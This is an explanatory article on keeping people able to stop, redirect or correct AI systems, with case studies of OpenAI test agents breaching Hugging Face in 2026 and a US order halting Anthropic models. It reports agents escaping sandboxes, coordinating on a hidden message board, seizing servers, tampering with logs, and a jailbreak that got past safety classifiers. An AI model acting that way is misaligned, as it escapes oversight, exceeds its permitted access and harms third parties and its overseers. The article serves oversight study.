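# Continuity of human oversight for AI: who must remain able to shut down, redirect or correct a system

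## What people need in order to stop, redirect or correct an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people watch an AI system and can intervene in what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. The overseers may work for the company that built the system, for a customer that uses it or for a public agency. Any of them can fall ill, change jobs, lose their clearance or be overruled by their superiors. Continuity of oversight means that somebody can still intervene after any such event.

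The subject became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI is one of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Some developers now have rules that their models must never resist a shutdown. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) approves of such rules but says they leave open which people hold the switch and who decides to use it.

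### Stopping, redirecting and correcting

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer runs many copies of the model at once on computers in data centres, where they answer requests that customers send over a network. Some copies work as AI agents, which use tools to take a series of actions with little human direction of each step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other national agencies, lists an agent's parts as a model, external tools, data sources, a memory, a planning routine and permissions that set what the agent may access. Some agents create other agents to do parts of a task. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* uses the word "harness" for the software that connects the model to files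 and accounts and controls which actions it can take. People can intervene at the harness even if the model ignores an instruction to stop.

Stopping an AI system takes little insight into how it works. An operator can revoke the agent's password, block its network address or cut the power. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, sorts such measures by level, from hardware and data centres to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, who may not be the developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad measures, such as disconnecting a single chip or a whole data centre. Broader measures interrupt more unrelated work. Whoever gives the order therefore has to know where the trouble comes from, what the mildest sufficient measure is, and whom to contact.

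Stopping an AI system does not undo what it has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and it will not repair a customer record that the agent has already altered. Some machines also cannot safely be switched off at once. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid uses the term "minimum risk state" for the condition such a machine must reach before it can safely be left. A driverless car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while an autonomous ship may have to keep sailing for several days to reach port.

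Redirecting a system means changing its task or its limits while it runs, which is the job of the engineers who manage its permissions. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent workload its own identity on the cloud platform, so that staff can narrow or revoke its access to particular resources. Redirecting a system requires more knowledge than halting it, because the engineer must know which permissions the task needs and when the system checks them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe systems that check permissions once, at start-up, then rely on the stored result. The agencies worry about intruders who exploit an outdated approval, but the same design could let an agent keep using permissions that an engineer had just withdrawn.

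Correcting a system means changing it so that the fault does not return, and far fewer people can do this. A programmer can look for the faulty line in conventional software, but a model's behaviour comes from its training: the data, the exercises on which its developers rewarded it, and their choices about what to leave out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, in which developers follow a system over many cases and recalibrate, redesign or retrain it. The radiologist needs medical knowledge, while the developers need to know how the system was made, because a repair may involve changing the data pipeline or fully retraining the model. A customer can put a filter in front of a faulty model or return to an older version, but the fault stays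 in the weights until someone who knows the training removes it. Even the developers may struggle. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) observes that people actively developing a complex software system very often do not understand what a change to its code will do, and that the problem is worse once active development has ended.

### Four conditions for an effective intervention

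An intervention works only if somebody has access, authority, knowledge and time. Access is a working technical path to the system, such as a password, a console or a cable to pull. Authority is the recognised right to use that path, and the right to halt a system is usually called stop authority. Knowledge covers what the system is doing, whether it is wrong, and what the intervention will cause. Time is the interval between when someone could first notice the problem and when it is too late to intervene.

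An invented case shows how these needs depend on one another. A wholesaler lets an agent order medicines for twelve hospitals. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, the agent starts cancelling insulin orders that it has wrongly classed as duplicates. The delivery lorries leave at six. Dana, the engineer on call, sees an alert and recognises the fault. She revokes the agent's access to the ordering system and re-enters the orders by hand, and the insulin goes out.

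Suppose that Dana's password lapsed on Friday, when her team moved to another department. She knows what is happening, has the authority to stop it and has four hours to act, but she can only phone around for someone whose password works. Or her password works, but only a director can order a suspension, and the director is on a long flight. Or Dana is ill, and her stand-in, who has full access and authority, sees that the night's orders are down by four per cent, doesn't recognise the problem and goes back to bed. Or the lorries leave at one minute past two, before anyone can act. Oversight fails if any one condition is missing, however strong the others are.

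Researchers list somewhat different requirements. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require an overseer to have causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions or a setting that disregards the overseer's actions by default. One reason to treat access and authority as separate requirements is that the button is a failure of the first and the setting a failure of the second. McDermid's list for the University of York is time, knowledge and skills. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for information, authority, independence and time.

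A person may have the access, authority, knowledge and time to intervene and still do nothing, so the will to act also matters, and it depends on self-control, good intentions and independence. One obstacle is boredom. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, where a normal person's mind wanders if the job is dull enough. Another is fear. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the power to stop a system to someone who does not report to the chief executive and whom the laboratory cannot dismiss. Such independence also supports the person's authority, because a right to stop the system has little practical effect if she would lose her job the first time she used it.

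One person need not meet all four conditions. Gaube and colleagues expect organisations to divide oversight among an operator who watches single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, and developers who analyse behaviour over time. No one then has to know everything, but the arrangement can create several single points of failure, people or parts whose loss disables the whole. If only the operator has access and only the developer understands the alarm, the absence of either disables oversight. A quorum, the minimum number of authorised people who must act together, guards against one person's error or malice but raises the number who must be within reach. Deputies cover ordinary absences but don't protect against a common cause, a single event that removes many people or safeguards at once, such as a legal order that applies to the expert and all three deputies.

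### Control, oversight and the feasibility of acting

Technical control, as Rosenbacke and colleagues define it, is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop the system, and it fails if the stop button is broken. Institutional control is whether identifiable people are in a position to decide to use those technical means, and it can fail if the director is absent. Institutional control depends on technical control but cannot guarantee it, and even a stop button that works perfectly gives little protection if nobody feels entitled to use it.

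The machinery for stopping an AI system and the institution responsible for using it need different tests. The machinery can be tested with what the Homeland Security News Wire calls a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent ordered to stop can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything, including when it works in a team of agents. The institution is tested when someone says no at an inconvenient moment, so Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the authority to stop a system as unproven until someone has used or tested it.

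Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational: it acts before or during a system's work, for instance through a programmed limit or a person who approves each decision. Oversight either reviews what has happened or belongs to policy and governance, and includes audits, accident reports and appeals against automated decisions. Oversight meant to prevent harm also needs control, because an alarm prevents harm only if someone can then intervene. Gaube and colleagues use "human oversight" more broadly, to cover both monitoring and intervening, which is closer to the everyday sense. Manheim and Homewood's narrower definition is still useful for thinking about continuity, because it shows that an organisation can lose control and keep oversight. Its auditors may still be reading logs and filing accurate reports long after the last person able to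 change the system has left.

Even capable overseers may not be in a position to intervene at a given moment. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate oversight capability from intervention feasibility. Capability covers the overseers' permissions, skills, willingness, grasp of the situation and coordination with one another. Feasibility depends on the circumstances: whether an available action addresses the risk, how much effort it takes, how much money and reputation would be lost, and what damage a mistaken intervention would do. Hiring a good successor restores capability, but it does not make intervention feasible if the company has meanwhile built its billing and customer service on the system, so that an hour's halt costs more than any manager will approve.

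### How continuity breaks

Continuity can fail in at least seven ways, and only some of them involve an empty chair.

- Illness and death remove a person without notice or handover. Whatever she had not written down goes with her.
- Resignation usually comes with notice, though people on their way out may have little wish to spend it writing manuals. If several colleagues leave over the same quarrel, their departures have a common cause.
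- Dismissal can end access within minutes, and the threat of it works earlier, on people who still have the job.
- Legal exclusion bars someone from a system by law or government order, although the person is able to help and the employer may want the help.
- Reorganisation can leave everyone employed and nobody responsible, when each of two teams takes the stop to be the other's business. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.
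- Loss of skill happens to people who stay. McDermid gives the example of highly automated driving, in which a once familiar action becomes rare and the driver may no longer carry it out well when the car calls for it.
- A system may become faster than its overseers, who are all at their posts and can no longer keep up.

Speed here means both the pace of operation and the pace of development. As an example of the first, Manheim and Homewood cite a car's fuel injection, which works too quickly for any human to supervise, so engineers control it through limits they define beforehand. On the second, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are concerned about "review debt", the unresolved findings about one generation of systems that a developer carries into the next, and do not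 treat any ratio between the two times as a threshold of danger.

When the person who set up an AI agent moves on, the agent keeps running, and its behaviour may not show that anyone has left. As Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an agent stores the instruction and not the purpose. They cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running on their systems, while only a fifth had a procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say its results should be treated as rough. They propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

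### People, procedures, mechanisms or public authority

A strong argument for relying on expert staff is their tacit knowledge, which they have not written down and often cannot fully write down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may sense from the shape of a curve that a batch of data is bad, yet be unable to explain how she knew. Experts can also deal with events that no manual covers. The list above shows the weakness of this approach, and McDermid adds that the overseer's knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. Otherwise, he warns, the human may end up "simply clicking 'OK'".

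Written procedures remain usable after the people who wrote them leave. For frontier developers, the main example is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks trigger which safeguards and who decides. With such rules, a newcomer knows what to do in an emergency, and people can settle disagreements before a crisis. But the rules can become outdated, and the company that wrote them can change them.

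A failsafe is a mechanism, built in advance, that halts or limits a system when something goes wrong. McDermid's example is the stock market system that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range. Failsafes suit cases in which people would react too slowly. Engineers must establish beforehand that the failsafe will detect trouble reliably and act in time, which is harder when the system can adapt while it is running. A failsafe may also depend on an unstated assumption that a person is present. Manheim and Homewood describe a driverless car that pulls over and waits for instructions when it encounters a fault. This design is sensible until the operator starts using the car for deliveries with nobody inside to notice.

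Public authority means that a law or an official can require a company to stop an AI system even if the company would rather continue. Several American proposals would require developers to provide a way to stop their systems, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that some would let officials order its use. Regulators with this authority don't have to rely on an employee's courage or an employer's goodwill, but McDermid points out that they need the knowledge and skills to exercise it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a government's power to regulate ends at its borders.

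In practice, organisations combine particular people, procedures, mechanisms and public authority, and while everything runs normally it is hard to tell which of these control depends on. A failsafe may need an engineer to reset it, and a procedure may work only because one long-serving employee knows how to read it. It becomes possible to tell when an expert leaves, a rule proves unworkable, a switch fails or a government steps in. For each such case, the questions are what control depended on and whether what remained was enough to stop, redirect or correct the system.

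## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: who noticed and who stopped them

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data sets for developers. OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that should have no outside contact, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. No person directed the break-in. OpenAI staff had first seen agents going online without permission more than six weeks earlier, but the company did not realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

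### From the first sighting to the halt

OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, gives the fullest account of what the staff did. Its chronology starts on 20 April, when agents left their first known file on an internal server that supplied them with software. On 12 May an agent left a request there for other agents, and the server gradually became a message board for agents in separate sandboxes. On 26 May agents got past their network restrictions and reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

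On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Security responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Agents kept using the server until it failed under the load late on 4 July. The next day, responders found evidence of an unauthorised takeover of the server, took it offline and cancelled the agents' passwords. They had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were on the internet again, and they soon had a new message board.

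Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's live systems and copied private program code. Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that they did so without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached its data.

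OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual account activity on the internal server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored with another company, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

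### Where the accounts differ

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. By their count, which Perez cites, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

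Published versions of the investigation give different dates for the period it covered. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI put in scope and ties the figure of 1,200 agents to that week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same dates. A web edition by Wijk and colleagues gives 26 June to 13 July. Both ranges leave out the sighting in May and the halt on 19 July, and the investigators studied the agents rather than the staff.

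So the public has little more than OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew and decided. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. There is therefore still no explanation of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June.

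OpenAI's staff saw the agents' activity before they understood it, so differing accounts of when the company knew can both be true. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew in late May that its models were getting online. The Indian Express writes that the agents went on for two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues relay a United Nations panel's version, in which engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's summary gives 19 July as the day it detected suspicious activity, but its chronology shows that this was the alert that led to the discovery and that staff had investigated two earlier ones.

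Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems but could not halt them, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Six days after the attack ended, OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs because of what agents were doing inside its own network.

### How long each step took

| Date | What happened | Days since the first sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | 0 |
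| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | 32 |
| 5 July | Responders open a security incident and take the server offline | 40 |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 46 |
| 19 July | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 54 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 55 |

Most of the delay came before anyone recognised the problem. The staff took 40 days to treat the agents' activity as a security incident, and had the server offline the same day they did. After the alert on 19 July, they needed five hours and 34 minutes to start stopping the runs. The attribution came last, four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Neither company needed it to act. Hugging Face closed its systems to an unknown intruder, and OpenAI stopped the runs before it knew about the damage elsewhere.

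Five and a half hours is quick for people investigating an unclear alert, but on 19 July it was long enough for the agents to read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gain control of more of OpenAI's own machines. At Hugging Face, they did much of their work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone.

The halt was also gradual. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had found only after the first shutdown. Wider training pauses followed.

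### Two discoveries that took longer

In June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew of the access in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Only the months of the first two events are known, so OpenAI took between one and three months to find out, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell the government. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the company on the day it saw the connection. Telling the victim quickly matters most when it has not noticed the intrusion, since it cannot close its systems to an intruder it does not know about.

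OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, another frontier developer, to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another firm's test environment and entered the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic announced the first three on 30 July and said the incidents went back to April, which puts the longest delay at three to four months.

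Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but nobody had searched it for this kind of behaviour. The search took only days once the company knew from OpenAI's case what to look for. At OpenAI, an alarm had gone off and people had looked into it. Anthropic therefore needs to search its files routinely, and OpenAI needs to respond better to alarms.

### Access and authority without understanding

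The on-call staff of 27 June are the clearest example of people who could act but did not understand what they saw. They presumably had access, since responders stopped runs of the same kind on 19 July. They had enough authority for their advice to carry weight, and they had time, because the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away. They also knew about the message board but had no reason to think that it mattered.

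Their judgement is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. In such a test, scanning a network can look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. A security engineer may see a contained test, while a specialist in model training would ask why agents in separate sandboxes are communicating.

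According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board on 5 and 6 July and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the information had not reached the people directing the repair.

This gap affected the repair. The fixes OpenAI lists for those two days concern the server, its passwords and the requests it would accept. One of the models that went back to work on 7 July had been in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Agents running on this model found a new way to leave messages and started the second board. The staff had stopped the activity for a while without correcting the system that produced it, and they could hardly have corrected it without knowing that the behaviour came from the models.

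It was less clear who had the authority to intervene than who had the access. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents of this kind, including who may pause or end the affected work, which suggests that its staff could not be sure of this before. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), describes emails in which two employees told executives, months before the incident, that monitoring during tests was inadequate. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the emails, but the employees remain anonymous. Nothing published connects the exchange to the advice given on 27 June, but staff who have heard such an answer have reason to expect that halting a test would be unwelcome.

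Hugging Face's defenders needed much less. They had access to their own systems and the authority to close them, and they did not have to know who the intruder was or why it was there.

### Would more staff, better monitoring or clearer duties have helped?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of circumstances: some ExploitGym tasks were impossible to complete as set, the models were unusually persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. The company concedes that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

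More staff might have shortened the last stage. The 19 July alert came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and a larger night shift might have begun stopping the runs before 17:37 UTC. But there is no sign that a lack of staff hampered the response to the 27 June alert, since responders investigated it and found the right test. Extra staff would also not have been a practical way to find what Anthropic missed. At five minutes each, reading 141,000 transcripts would take one person more than six years of full-time work.

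Searching on that scale requires software. OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with the model's actions. The company says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim about its own product after it knew what to look for. Even if the claim is right, the staff had more notice than that in practice. The internal team saw agents online 46 days before the attack, and the responders had 14 days.

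An AI monitor that reads an agent's reasons for going online might also accept a bad justification, much as a tired engineer might. When the METR and Redwood investigators used AI models to analyse the records, the agents' own reasoning often swayed the results. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express.

Clearer duties would probably have made the greatest difference. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are called at any hour for the most serious alerts and must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so such a rule would have favoured a pause two weeks before the attack, even though nobody yet understood what the agents were doing. The rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop, so the person on call does not have to fully understand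 the activity first.

Such a rule still depends on how the company grades an alert. If staff class network scanning in a hacking test as routine, the 30-minute clock never starts. OpenAI is therefore also working out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and which teams must take part in the response. If such requirements had been in force in May, the team that saw the message board would have had someone to tell. OpenAI is also building tools that halt all tests of a given type and end them automatically if the staff on call do not respond. The automatic shutdown is meant for times when nobody is there, so it would not have helped on 27 June, when someone was present.

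### What the halt shows about more capable systems

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, examined the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief of 21 September, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel finds that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably keep AI agents under control, particularly as agents become more capable, harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. It sees OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The brief itself, *AI Agents, Misalignment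 and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

The alerts support the panel's caution. OpenAI's responders acted because agents scanned the network, overloaded a server and used accounts in unusual ways. These actions were conspicuous, and a more careful system might have avoided them. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, so they were already making some effort at concealment. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as also writing that monitoring and response failed, along with network isolation and password handling.

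Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. Agents did take over machines at the company, which had to rebuild an entire cluster. But even if OpenAI could not reliably constrain its agents, its staff could still halt them by stopping the runs once they decided to.

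There are good reasons not to treat the incident as typical. The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Frenkel and colleagues that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, whose security and training practices he called poor. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warns in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". He adds that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do.

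Kokotajlo's point is hard to extend to the behaviour as a whole, because Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems. The reduced safeguards are a stronger objection, because they make it unsafe to infer from ExploitGym how often a customer's agent would do the same. They are less relevant to the human delay, because OpenAI's alarms were working and its staff responded to them. Developers also test new models internally before release, so the people who run these tests may be the first to face a more capable system, possibly with some of its safeguards switched off.

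## The US order that barred foreign staff from Anthropic's newest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals from access to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including some who had worked on the models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers that evening. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had built a new safeguard, and Fable 5 went back online worldwide on 1 July.

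### From the release to the return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block any that might help a cyberattack.

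On 11 June Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past such safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed sources, reports that at least five other companies also contacted the government. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, Anthropic then received a call at 1 pm giving it 90 minutes to do so, without details of the threat. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

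The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before sending either model abroad or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

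Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days. Perez points out that the government restored access in stages and based on evidence, which laws about stopping AI almost never provide for.

### How an export rule reaches staff inside the United States

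American export rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a French engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the file counts as exported to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of a foreign person excludes citizens and lawful residents. A researcher born abroad who holds a green card, the American permit for permanent residence, could therefore keep working.

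Anthropic could apply for licences, but this was a slow way to get a team back. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that each deemed-export licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employer must keep the applicant away from the controlled work until officials decide.

Lawyers doubt that the rule covers everyone Lutnick applied it to. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and someone who types a question to Fable 5 sees only the reply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Employees who handle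 the weights are in a weaker legal position, because the weights and the model's design together make up the working model. The Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights is probably a release. A court could therefore strike down the ban for customers but leave it in place for the engineers who know the model best.

Anthropic withdrew the models from Americans too because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Knowing a customer's location was not enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Checking direct customers would not have identified the person behind each request either, because many requests come from software. The National Law Review gives the examples of internal company tools and autonomous agents that call a model automatically, so a foreign employee may use it without ever logging in.

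The government seems to have expected this result. According to an American official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei read the letter, realised that the models would have to go offline and phoned Lutnick, who answered that this was the goal. The ban on foreigners thus served to halt the product. Perez notes that the president's executive order on AI of 2 June had provided no legal basis for such a halt.

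### Who could still work on the models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered its foreign employees. Gold writes for CNN in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that many of them would be unable to access the two models. Neither gives a number. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, which shows how much American AI research owes to immigrants. But that group includes citizens and green-card holders, whom the order did not affect, so the estimate does not measure how many Anthropic employees lost access.

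Some press reports named individuals, but a foreign birthplace is not evidence that the order applied to someone. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* presents one researcher as shut out because of nationality, but the article says the researcher holds a green card and was exempt. It also lists a colleague as affected without giving a source for that person's immigration status. Anthropic declined to confirm details about any employee.

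The two letters allow a firmer statement about groups.

| Group | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After the controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff in the United States who are citizens or green-card holders | Not covered by the order | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred from both models without a licence | Free to use Mythos 5; still barred from Fable 5 | No licence needed |
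| Approved organisations | No access | Mythos 5, including for their foreign staff | Mythos 5; Fable 5 from 1 July |
| General public | No access | No access | Fable 5 from 1 July |

The second stage meant that for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not the one with more, which was the version the company was trying to repair.

That repair was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. In the month before the release, the company had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on such safeguards. It has not said which of them built the classifier or how many were foreign. Axios reports that Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and that a co-founder, Tom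 Brown, could go through how the models behave under stress line by line with government specialists.

It is also unclear how much of this work the order affected. A classifier is a separate system, and the letter named only the two large models. A foreign engineer might have been allowed to train the classifier, but she could hardly have tested it properly without sending requests to Fable 5. Citizens and permanent residents most likely did all the work that involved the models themselves, but this is an inference from the rules.

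### A stop within hours and a repair within weeks

The halt was complete less than five hours after the letter arrived. The repair took another 18 days and required people who knew the model and its safeguards, but the order that led to the halt had also barred some of those people from the model.

It is impossible to tell how much barring foreign staff slowed the repair. The official who spoke to Axios said that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, rejected Anthropic's first changes and asked for more. Several agency heads then had to approve the result. Any of these steps could have taken as long with the full staff present.

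The repair was also comparatively easy, because the classifier is separate from the model and the weights didn't have to change. Fixing a fault in the weights would have required the people who trained the model, and losing even a few of them might have mattered far more. A ban by nationality can remove many people at once, which could leave a company without a quorum.

While both models were offline, a slow repair was expensive and inconvenient, but it exposed no customer to the fault. An order that excludes the engineers is more dangerous when the system stays in use, for instance because a hospital or a power company cannot do without it.

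Outside testers also lost access. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* raises the concern that the order shut out the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that had tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. He relays reports that the British prime minister asked for an exemption and that the US government refused.

The letter of 26 June shows that the government could distinguish between the two purposes. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the sentence that exempts "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The first letter could have included the same exemption. Customers would still have lost the models, because the company could not sort them by nationality, but all of its staff could have worked on the repair from the first evening.

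### The government's case

Officials had reason to take the warning seriously. Anthropic had called the underlying model too dangerous to release broadly, and Fable 5's safety depended on safeguards that a major cloud provider said it had bypassed. In one case the model had produced code that showed how to exploit a weakness. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argues that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

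The government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, but the company would not, according to an official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official says the models had to remain locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. A source close to the administration complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at Commerce, told Congress that the decision followed the government's own assessment of the risks, not a telephone call. He added, S&P Global (2026) reports, that such a letter, unlike a licence application, does not need review by other departments.

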